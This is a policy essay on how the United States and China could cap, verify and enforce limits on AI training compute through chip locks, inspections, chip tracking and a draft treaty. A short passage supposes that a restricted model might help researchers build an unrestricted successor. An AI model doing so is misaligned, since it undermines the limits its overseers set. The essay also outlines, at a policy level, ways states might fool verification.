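A limit built into an AI chip would apply wherever the chip was. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which each chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. The second processor could report on the chip's work to other governments or block a training run that was too large.

The blocking version is the more ambitious form of self-binding. Aarne and Petrie propose that the chips accept new rules only if every major government in the agreement has signed them cryptographically. A president who wanted to abandon a cap could withdraw from the treaty but couldn't rewrite the rules on the chips. His quickest lawful way out would be to make new chips without the restriction, but that would take time, and others might notice.

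This technology is not ready. Nvidia's H100 already counts the operations it performs, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges these counters weak against a determined opponent because software can access them. He cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. They could spread faster if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year. Restricted chips would then provide 84 per cent of all computing power two years after they became compulsory. But chips sold before the requirement took effect would remain unrestricted, and there would be enough of them for many very large training runs.

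American law is moving towards something much weaker. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may add to the annual defence bill, would make exporters help verify where advanced chips are. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the chip industry's lobby called the requirements "potentially infeasible", while Nvidia's staff privately told Representative Bill Foster that they could meet them. Reuters reported that Foster had earlier wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes text from the bill that covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. That text would let the United States check on other countries without binding itself.

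Beijing already suspects American chips. Nvidia said publicly in 2025 that its products had no backdoors and that no secret backdoor is "good", according to the Taipei Times (2025). Yet Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has admitted it can estimate where its chips are from the time they take to exchange messages with its servers. To address such distrust, Aarne and Petrie propose putting two guard processors in each device, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Neither side would then have to trust the other's processor, though both would have to trust the enclosure around both processors.

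The worst failure would be one-sided. If China found a way to unlock its chips and America's stayed locked, the limit would hold back only the country that was keeping it. Aarne and Petrie's model shows why this matters. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1, winning a race *W* and losing it 0. If *h* is the chance that the race ends in disaster for both, and *b* is the chance that the first side to break the agreement wins, neither side gains by breaking it when

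*W*(1 − *h*)*b* < 1.

With *W* at 1.5 and *h* at 10 per cent, the agreement holds as long as *b* is below 74 per cent. Aarne and Petrie think that good detection could keep it there. But in the earlier quarterly game, a decisive advantage was worth 10 and compliance 3, which makes *W* about 3.3. Then *b* must stay below about a third, so even an equal chance of winning would be reason enough to break the agreement.

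Chips that only report violations leave both sides free to respond immediately, which keeps *b* near one half. Locked chips make a violation harder, but if one side manages it anyway, *b* could rise much higher. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect an agreement based on reporting to be more stable in most cases, even though it is easier to leave. The exception is a world in which a few hours of unrestricted computing could decide everything, which they don't find plausible at present.

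Weapons could in theory carry similar limits. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields" in 1987, weapons whose construction prevents their use in a first strike. Nuclear weapons already have locks that stop anyone from firing them without authorisation, but those locks restrain individual officers, not the government. A limit based on location would be easier to build than one based on recognising aggression, since the weapon would only have to detect its own position. But a location limit can be easy to remove if it exists only in software. In January 2025 the Chinese manufacturer DJI replaced most of its drones' no-fly zones in the United States with warnings.

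Active shields would also have to make up most of a country's arsenal, or the country could attack with its other weapons. Each government would have reason to argue for a definition of aggression that it secretly knew how to fake.

### The next generation

A limit on today's systems may not apply to the ones that replace them, as the navies found with aircraft carriers. Even if every American model refused to help threaten China's survival, one of them might still help researchers build a successor without that restriction. Patell and Guest consider requiring each model to refuse to work on any successor that lacks the restriction. They think this would be extremely hard to achieve, because developers can't yet reliably control even one generation of models.

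Another gap is that a model could refuse every request to design a weapon and still help invent materials or sensors that engineers later put into one. A rule broad enough to prevent this would also block much useful science, so a country that accepted it would have a growing incentive to drop it.

### A joint laboratory

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading American AI developer with a leading Chinese one, under a name such as "OpenSeek", to remove the reason for the race. The joint lab would get more money and chips than any competitor. It would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country. As long as this was the best AI lab in the world, neither government would fall behind the other.

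They prefer a joint laboratory to a promise to share models because either country could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. But a government could still use what its researchers learned at the laboratory in a secret project at home, so the laboratory would need some way to check that nobody was doing frontier work elsewhere.

Leaving would be quick, since each country could take a copy of the latest model and call its own researchers home. That might be tolerable if both left equally strong. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the two countries to split the computing power for running models about equally. On the figures above, the United States has 72 per cent of the world's AI compute and China has 10 per cent. If the split covered all their compute, each would have 41 per cent, and the United States would have to hand over more than two-fifths of its compute.

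The International Space Station is the most encouraging precedent. The American side provides most of the power and Russian engines help keep the station in orbit, so neither country can easily run it alone. Russia announced in 2022 that it would leave after 2024, then agreed to stay until 2028. An AI model that either partner can copy would not create this dependence. American politics is also much less favourable to a project with China than to one with Russia. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government without special approval.

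### The case against irreversibility

The firmer a commitment is, the more damage it does if it was a mistake. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An automatic penalty would take effect without anyone making that kind of judgment.

Even with good sensors, a large share of alarms can be false. Suppose a monitoring system catches 90 per cent of violations and raises a false alarm in one in every hundred years without a violation. If the chance of a violation is 2 per cent a year, about one alarm in three will be false. If each alarm triggered the destruction of billions of dollars' worth of data centres, an enemy would also have a strong reason to fake one.

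Rules can also be wrong. Nobody knows which capabilities will be most dangerous in ten years, so a permanent limit might restrict harmless work while missing the real threat. Patell and Guest point out that people need to be able to change an AI system's goals to correct its mistakes. A method that made a principle impossible to remove would weaken that ability, and someone could use it to lock in a bad principle.

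A country that controls whether a commitment can be reversed can also use that control to demand concessions. A country that hosts American chips could threaten to seize them over an unrelated dispute. A government whose signature is necessary for new chip rules could refuse to sign until it got a concession on trade. The danger is greatest if only one side has given something up permanently, as Ukraine did with its warheads.

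### Expiry dates and joint release

An expiry date limits the harm from a bad rule to a few lost years, but both sides may have to race when the date arrives. In the quarterly game, a government loses nothing by cheating in the last quarter before a limit expires. If the other side expects this, it has little reason to comply in the quarter before that, and in theory the whole agreement can unravel. Renewing the limit well before it expires, as governments sometimes do with treaties, makes this less likely.

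Under joint release, a limit stays in force until both governments agree to lift it. The limit has no set end date, and the governments can still correct an error that hurts them both. But if an error helps one of them, that government can refuse to correct it.

Aarne and Petrie propose that every signatory would have to approve a new chip rule, and that each rule would expire after a set period, such as three months. If the signatories couldn't agree on a replacement, a majority could extend the existing rule, so that no single government could shut down everyone's chips by blocking a new one.

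This doesn't work for the United States and China by themselves, because a majority of two parties requires both to agree. If either could extend the old rule alone, it might secretly do so for some of its own data centres after agreeing to a stricter rule. A third signatory, perhaps a group of other countries, could break the deadlock. The safest arrangement would allow the third party to help extend old rules but not to help impose new ones, because otherwise it could join one power in writing rules against the other.

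Aarne and Petrie would also like chips to fall back on a basic set of permissions when their rules expire, instead of switching off. Small jobs and models that the signatories had already approved would keep running. This fallback would be very hard to build at first, but it would make refusing to sign a much weaker threat, because a deadlock would stop frontier training while hospitals and banks kept working.

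## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Locked chips, deposits and notice periods protect the other side only if it learns of a breach while it can still respond. Verification, the collection and checking of evidence of compliance, is meant to provide that warning. It can deter cheating without catching every violation, as long as it catches enough of them early enough that cheating isn't worth the risk. But governments, including some with nothing to hide, have often refused the inspections this requires.

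### Why honest states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom agree to limit arms because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. They reason that arms races are expensive, so rivals should usually prefer a limit, and that fear of secret cheating doesn't explain why agreements are rare, because a state can show that it is complying by letting the other side inspect.

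1. One state could arm in secret. The other offers it something in return for not arming, such as better terms in a dispute.
2. The offer works only if the second state would probably discover any cheating. This sets a minimum level of inspection, which is higher if the forbidden weapon is quick to build, would greatly change the balance of power, or resembles something civilian.
3. Inspection also reveals weaknesses, and so improves the inspecting state's prospects in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point it would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. This sets a maximum.
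4. If spies and satellites already provide the minimum, the two states can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise they can make one only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

Suppose the United States needs a 70 per cent chance of catching a forbidden training run, but with enough access for more than a 50 per cent chance, it would also learn how to cripple China's data centres. Even if both governments wanted the limit, no level of inspection would make it safe for both.

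If inspections revealed only cheating, a deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat. In the quarterly game, by contrast, even instant detection could not deter a government with a good enough chance of a decisive advantage. The results differ because Coe and Vaynman let the other side offer concessions in return for compliance, and assume that a race wastes at least as much as those concessions are worth. They show in an online appendix that their main results still hold when both states can arm, as the United States and China can.

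Iraq is their starkest case. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that had concealed the programmes, which also protected Saddam himself. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had something to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

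Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It particularly didn't want France, which relied on a British security guarantee, to find out. The naval treaties of the period managed without inspectors because battleships took years to build, so spies and newspapers were unlikely to miss them.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can provide for checks on compliance without exposing secrets. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them at its own secret sites. The final treaty allowed much narrower inspections. At a missile factory, for example, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

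The theory fits these cases well, but Iraq is an extreme one because the main power behind the inspections was trying to bring down the government. The trade-off also depends partly on how leaders judge the danger. Soviet leaders accepted inspectors in the 1980s after deciding that their military had exaggerated it, so it is hard to predict which inspections a government will refuse.

### What AI inspectors would learn

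In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies this argument to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare very large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. To check the size of a run, inspectors might ask for chip counts, network traffic and details of the training. They could also use this information to work out how quickly the other country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which data centres do national-security work. Better AI might later extract secrets from records that looked harmless when a government handed them over.

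China would also worry that a complete list of its AI chips would include smuggled ones, whose serial numbers could lead American investigators to the sellers. Beijing might therefore ask for an amnesty, or offer to declare only its total computing power, a total that would be much harder to check.

American laboratories are ahead, so they have more to lose if inspectors learn their methods. But the United States already reveals much through company announcements, planning records and a free press. China may therefore need less access to American sites than the United States needs to Chinese ones, which would make it awkward to insist on identical inspections.

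Daley wants monitoring equipment that separates the evidence of compliance from everything else, as the missile sensor did. The inspected country should also be able to check what the equipment collected and kept. He says it is still conjecture whether this can work for AI against a determined government.

### Turning a cap into claims that someone can check

Suppose the two governments agree that neither will allow a training run above 10²⁷ operations. Inspectors can't observe compliance directly, but they can check how many AI chips each country has, where the chips are, what they are used for, and whether any hidden sites remain.

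The count has to be very accurate. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that capacity. A run of 10²⁷ operations would then need about 320,000 chips for three months. On the earlier estimates, China has a little under 4 million H100-equivalents, so missing 1 per cent of them would leave about 40,000 uncounted, enough for an eighth of such a run. Missing 1 per cent of the American total would leave 270,000 uncounted, enough for more than four-fifths. The same percentage error would therefore give the United States much more room to cheat.

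Inspectors also have to work fast. The Indiana data centre mentioned earlier, with about 700,000 H100-equivalents, could finish the forbidden run in 41 days using all its chips. Inspectors who received records once a month and took two weeks to analyse them might discover the run only after it was over. As Daley points out, someone may already have copied the model by then. Large sites would therefore need almost continuous monitoring.

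In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Advanced chips are easier to track because few companies make them, while data centres are becoming harder to find because several small sites can increasingly train one model together. Inspectors could begin by counting the chips at declared sites and installing cameras to show whether any are removed.

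That wouldn't account for chips that had already disappeared. At congressional hearings in early December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had been unaware that Nvidia chips were being diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed. A foreign inspector will struggle to trace chips if the manufacturer and its own government can't agree on where they went.

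Inspectors could audit what known chips are doing. Each data centre would keep a log of its work, and the inspectors would rerun a sample of it on computers that both countries trusted. They would then add up the unexplained chip-hours and see whether these were enough for a forbidden run.

The sample can be small. If a cheat has forged 300 entries and inspectors rerun 1 per cent of all entries at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of picking at least one forgery. This assumes that a rerun always exposes a forgery. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats reliable detection as an open problem, because a cheat could design code and data to pass the test.

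Another method is to restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer users' questions, because sending text takes little bandwidth, but they couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would learn very little about the work and wouldn't need to see any code. But AI agents that do research also run this way, so the method would do less to slow AI research done by AI.

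### Six layers and a shared data centre

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, with one using network taps that intercept data passing between chips and the other using sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

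Several imperfect layers of verification can together catch most violations. If three layers each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation and failed independently, a cheat would escape all of them one time in eight. But whistleblowers, interviews and human spies would not fail independently, because all three depend on someone who knows the truth and will reveal it. A government that staffed a secret site with a small, loyal team might defeat all three at once.

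*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also proposes a data centre whose hardware and software both countries would inspect. It could analyse both countries' confidential records and release only an answer, such as whether any run had exceeded the cap. The principle, as Lawfare explains it, is that one party runs an agreed program on its private data and the other can confirm that the result is genuine without seeing the data. A shared data centre would do some of a neutral inspector's work, but it would raise the same fear that the rival's spies might get inside.

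| Method | Maturity | Lead time | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Usable now | Little, once inspectors have access | Undeclared chips |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Many precedents | Little | Loyal or frightened staff |
| National intelligence | In use | None for existing sources | Evidence that is hard to share |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Needs small changes to existing technology | Probably short, but no firm estimate | Needs physical access, and permits AI research by agents |
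| Network taps and secure processors | Early pilots | Under two years to design and test one version, then installation | Unproven against a state that fakes its records |
| Power sensors and reruns | Parts exist | Probably years | Forged work that passes the test |
| Security features inside chips | Partly on sale | Probably years | Distrust of the manufacturer, and old chips that may need replacing |
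| Mutually verified data centre | Design only | A few years of serious effort | Hardware that both sides trust |

Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make verification possible. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, namely that developers can spread training over many sites, that compute needs fall quickly, and that a treaty covers even secret military uses. They expect verification for AI-enabled weapons to be limited even after five years.

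Five years is a long time for a technology that changes this fast, but at the growth rate used earlier, nearly all AI compute would by then come from new chips. Manufacturers could therefore build in the monitoring equipment if governments agreed on a design early enough.

Chinese and Western researchers have started to work on this together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they treat as complementary. Inspections and interviews seem to belong to the first group, cryptographic evidence to the second, and monitoring equipment in data centres to the third. On the evidence above, oversight is the closest to being usable, but it depends on access and honest staff. Proof works for some less sensitive computing, but it may be years before it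 can withstand a hostile state. Infrastructure still has to be built and installed. Shih and colleagues do not offer a ready-made scheme, and they say that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing, with officials and companies involved.

The paper's joint authorship is encouraging, though it doesn't commit either government. Technical evidence also has some public support in China. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), favours tamper-evident records and cryptographic proofs that keep a model's weights and data hidden.

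### Tests with real chips

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips already offer confidential computing, which can support credible claims about data without revealing it. This works at a limited scale for computations that aren't very sensitive. Protecting a military model from a rival state would require much more secure data centres.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two companies' tests of verification on racks of Nvidia chips. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with reruns on H200s. Lucid Computing is running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan, and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo's account gives no results for either project, so it is evidence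 that the work has begun, but not that the methods can withstand a government's attempts to defeat them.

Daley cites a narrower success, in which researchers measured and reduced the information leaked during six small verification tasks. They didn't test a whole monitoring system against a hostile state. A technical post, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, proposes a near-term design that avoids one of the hardest requirements. It also notes that checks have to be especially hard to evade if a rule also covers military AI.

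The best precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) credit it with helping arms-control agreements progress. The experiment tested the equipment where the two governments would have to use it, which no test of AI verification has yet done.

### What the developers asked Washington for

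Asked whether the United States would consider pausing frontier AI if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* treats his answer as a reason to develop technology that lets each side check on the other.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI progress. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, argued that AI systems might soon do enough AI research to push progress beyond human understanding or control, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). It did not ask for an immediate pause.

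By early August the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. This is unusually broad support from people whose work a limit would restrict, but governments would still have to make the hardest choices, including how much access to give a rival.

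The following month the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended that the government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The government's publicly known response has been much narrower. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October, commissioned a report on AI risks, and told the official Emil Michael to set up incident reporting. The report and the incident reporting could be useful, but neither would let Washington check a Chinese training run.

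In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act, published in early December, comes closer to the letter's subject. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the first bill to tackle pacing directly. It would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or the inputs used to develop them. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and it would cover American companies, not Chinese ones. It could still give the US government experience in checking a limit at home. As of early December, there was no public sign of the international programme that the letter's signatories wanted.

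### If there is no equivalent of naval tonnage

*AI Dialogue with China* (May 2026), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that Washington should talk to Beijing but sign nothing. R Street says AI has no equivalent of the tonnage that navies counted under the Washington Naval Treaty. The number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to what it can do, and a research programme that breaks a treaty may look just like one that keeps it, so a limit would constrain only the country that honoured it.

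R Street's two examples support different conclusions. Japan left the naval treaty openly, so better counting would not have prevented its departure. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme fits the objection much better, because a state can hide a weapons laboratory among legitimate ones.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how dual civilian and military use affects a technology's prospects for arms control. Daley draws on it to contrast missile silos, which are large and distinctive, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI falls somewhere between them, because a large data centre is easy to see but it is hard to tell from outside what its chips are doing. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on what the rule limits.

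| Rule | What inspectors could count or check | Does the objection defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on AI chips | Chips made, sold and installed | No, although smuggling weakens the count |
| A cap on the size of training runs | Chip-hours | Not while large runs need many chips |
| Safety tests before release | Whether the released model is the one that inspectors tested | Partly, because a country may have another model or the tests may miss a danger |
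| A ban on a dangerous research method | Code and staff, with deep access | Mostly |
| Human approval for every strike by an armed drone | A software setting that can change after an inspection | Yes, with present methods |

Tonnage was also an imperfect measure, as the aircraft carriers showed, but it worked for a time because battleships were slow to build and hard to hide. Compute may be useful for a similar reason, as long as the most dangerous models require a lot of it.

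That may not last. Suppose the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁷ operations would take about 4 × 10²⁵. Training it in three months would require about 12,000 chips instead of 320,000. The old cap would still be easy to check, but it would no longer prevent anyone from building the model. Some methods also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which requires no new training run.

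The two governments could lower the cap every year, but inspectors would then have to watch many more sites. Scher and Thiergart already worry about secret training spread across sites with as few as 5,000 chips. Each reduction would bring in more companies, universities and military sites, with more secrets to protect. R Street's objection would therefore become stronger over time, even against rules that can withstand it today.

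No method will remove all doubt, so each government has to decide how much it can accept. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. The two sides could not agree on this and other terms, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check. For an AI cap, the equivalent numbers would be the smallest secret run inspectors must be able to find and how many days they have to find it. If the governments don't set those numbers, opponents of the cap in either capital can point to a smaller run the inspectors might miss.

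## Enforcing a rule when either power may be the violator

Even if inspectors find a forbidden training run in time, someone still has to make the violator stop. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions on most countries or authorise force against them, but the United States and China can each veto any such decision. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes rather than trust. But it is difficult to find anyone who could apply those brakes to a superpower.

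### What courts have achieved

Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, in April 1984. The United States had mined Nicaragua's harbours and was arming the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The United States argued that the court had no authority to hear the case. When it lost that argument, it stopped taking part, and in October 1985 it announced that it would no longer accept the court's general jurisdiction.

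On 27 June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force and owed Nicaragua compensation. The House of Representatives had voted two days earlier to give the Contras $100 million, and the aid became law that October. Nicaragua asked the Security Council to enforce the judgment, as the UN Charter allows, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

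Some of what the court called for happened later. Congress refused further military aid to the Contras in February 1988, and in March 1990 the United States lifted a trade embargo that the court had also found unlawful. But Congress acted after the Iran-Contra scandal and a regional peace plan, and the embargo ended because Nicaraguans had voted their government out. The new government, which wanted American aid, dropped the compensation claim in 1991, and the United States never paid.

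China lost almost as completely in July 2016, in a case the Philippines brought under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The tribunal found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over resources in most of the South China Sea. It also found that China had unlawfully kept Filipinos from fishing at Scarborough Shoal. China had refused to take part, and it called the award null and void.

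Three months later, Chinese ships let Filipino fishermen return to the waters around the shoal. President Rodrigo Duterte had just visited Beijing and set the award aside, so his friendliness probably had more to do with the concession than the tribunal's ruling did. By September 2023 relations had worsened, and the Chinese coastguard laid a floating barrier across the entrance to the lagoon. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a research project in Washington, judged in 2019 that China was complying with only two of 11 parts of the award.

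A court for AI disputes would probably be no better at stopping a violator. It might still settle whether a violation had happened, which voters and other governments need to know before they can punish anyone. But both powers would have to accept its jurisdiction in advance and show it secret evidence.

### A draft with two founders

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that relies on the two powers instead of a court for enforcement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published it in November 2025. The terms below are from the text as it stood in May 2026.

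The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about three times as many, so the limit is well below what companies already use. Further training of existing models may use at most 10²³ operations. For any run above 10²², the developer has to hand over its code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

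Within 120 days, each country must also move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold because 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

An Executive Council governs the agreement, and a technical body does the daily work. The council starts with only two members, the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* says it may never have any others. Both countries must agree to every new decision, and each can veto what the technical body does.

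This arrangement makes sense for enforcing the rule against everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without wider enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The United States and China could together deny almost any other country the chips for a large project, and few governments would want to defy both.

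### When a founder cheats

It works much less well if one of the founders is the violator.

| Article | What it provides | If a founder cheats |
|---|---|---|
| III, the council | Both founders agree on the budget and the head of the technical body | The cheat can block the next budget and the next appointment |
| IV, training | Inspectors from both countries approve larger runs | Works for runs that the cheat declares |
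| V, chip sites | Each country updates its list of chips every 90 days | Works for declared chips while inspectors have access |
| VI, chip production | Both founders approve any sale of chip-making machines | Works, because the other founder can refuse |
| VII, chip use | The technical body can order a site to switch off chips it can't check | The cheat can veto the order |
| IX, research | Founders interview researchers and place auditors in risky organisations | Depends on access that the cheat controls |
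| X, intelligence | Each founder gets all the data and runs its own intelligence effort | Works |
| X, challenge inspections | Up to 20 a year in each country, if both founders agree | The cheat can refuse |
| XI, disputes | The council decides whether there was a violation | The cheat can refuse to convict itself |
| XII, protective actions | Any member may act on credible evidence | Works, even alone |
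| XIV, amendments | Both founders agree | The cheat can't weaken the rules alone, and the other can't strengthen them |
| XV, withdrawal | A year's notice, during which the leaver gives up its chips | Depends on the leaver's cooperation |

Suppose American intelligence finds signs of a secret run at a Chinese military site. Washington complains, and Beijing has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation is poor, Washington can ask for a challenge inspection. Beijing would have to open the site within 24 hours if the council approved the inspection, but the council can't approve it without Beijing's vote. Washington could block an inspection of a suspicious American site in the same way.

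Even a suspect that cooperated fully could take up to six days to explain itself and open the site. This is quick for arms control, but the Indiana data centre described earlier could pass 10²⁴ operations in an hour and do about 145 times that in six days. The low limit provides some margin, because a run of that size would still be smaller than those used to train the largest existing models. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take the same data centre 41 days, so the other founder would more likely have weeks than hours to respond.

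Whistleblowers are more useful here than inspectors, because the accused country can't veto them. The draft requires members to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. A Chinese engineer who reached the United States could therefore give evidence of what Beijing had kept inspectors from seeing.

Article XII sets out most of what the accuser could do with the evidence. It allows a member to respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber operations or military force against the facilities. Other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues made these terms explicit because they consider deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement".

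The article rests on a broad reading of the right of self-defence. The UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and in the Nicaragua case the International Court of Justice held that even supplying weapons to rebels was not an armed attack. It would be even harder to describe a training run as one. A government that had broken the limit would also be unlikely to keep its promise not to retaliate when another country bombed its data centre.

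The council is supposed to review each protective action and decide whether it was necessary. Since both founders must agree on the decision, a founder that attacked on weak evidence could veto any criticism of itself, so the veto power protects that founder as well as one that cheats.

The withdrawal terms are strict enough to encourage secret cheating. A country that leaves has to destroy its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making machines, or transfer them to council-approved control. For the United States, that would mean about 27 million H100-equivalents, worth roughly $840 billion at $500,000 for every 16. A president who had decided to leave would not comply, and would have reason either to stay in the agreement formally and build in secret, or to leave and ignore the requirement.

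*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, shows one way to weaken the veto. Its 15-member council consists of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected countries. A simple majority can order a challenge inspection, so neither Washington nor Beijing could block the order alone. Either could still refuse to let inspectors in, but defying a lawful order would be a breach that everyone could see. The two powers might dislike giving other countries that much influence. A council of two could provide some of the same benefit if inspections went ahead unless both members voted to stop them.

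### Suspending the limit in return

If the council can't act, the accuser has to impose some other penalty itself or find another country that will impose one. The options differ in whom they can hurt, how quickly, and whether they would restrain both powers equally.

| Response | Whom it can hurt | How fast | Equal for both powers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal suspension | Either, but China more | At once in law, weeks or months in practice | No, because America has more chips |
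| Snapback | Whoever loses something when the penalty returns | 30 days in the Iran deal, once someone starts it | Only if similar penalties await both |
| Throttling | Mainly China | Weeks for new supplies, about a year to make a large difference | No, though China can withhold minerals |
| Mutual sabotage | Either | Possibly hours, possibly months | Depends on what each can find and reach |
| Refusal by chip-supply states | Either | Months | No, because most rely on Washington |
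| Middle-power sanctions | Exporters in either country | Months or years | In law, but not in trade |
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer models in Europe | Probably months | In law, but American companies have more to lose |

Reciprocal suspension is the simplest way to enforce a treaty. When one party to a two-party treaty commits a serious breach, international law allows the other to suspend all or part of the treaty without anyone's permission.

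In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START. The United States responded by withholding data and notifications that it owed Russia, but both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits on nuclear weapons. This avoided an open arms race until the treaty expired three years later. But without inspections, American officials could no longer confirm that Russia was within the limits.

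A partial response of this kind could also work for AI. If one side carried out an illegal run for two quarters, the other could exceed the cap for two quarters before both returned to it. In the quarterly game described earlier, complying is worth 3 a quarter and cheating 5. If the cheat gets 0 while the other side takes its turn, this deters cheating when

*d*ᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(3 − 0).

With *d* at 0.9, someone has to detect the violation within three quarters, compared with six if the penalty is the collapse of the whole agreement. A smaller penalty therefore requires faster inspectors. It also does less harm if the accusation was wrong, and the violator has a reason to accept it because losing the agreement would be worse. But the matching run might be as dangerous as the run that prompted it.

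The larger problem is that the two powers would not gain equally from suspending the cap. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so if Beijing suspended the cap in response to American cheating, it would reopen a race it expected to lose. It might do better to suspend something Washington needs more, such as access to Chinese data centres or supplies of minerals.

Trade has given the two governments practice at enforcing agreements against each other. *Drawing The Geopolitical Boundaries Around AI* (Sehgal and Harrison, 2025) describes the one-year truce they agreed to in October 2025, which eased American tariffs and postponed Chinese restrictions on rare earths. Each government could restore what it had suspended if the other broke the truce. The truce did not cover American controls on AI chips.

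### A penalty that returns by itself

A snapback is a penalty that returns automatically unless someone acts to stop it. When the Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, Western governments feared that Russia or China would later veto any attempt to restore them. The negotiators therefore agreed that once a participant formally complained of serious non-compliance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning.

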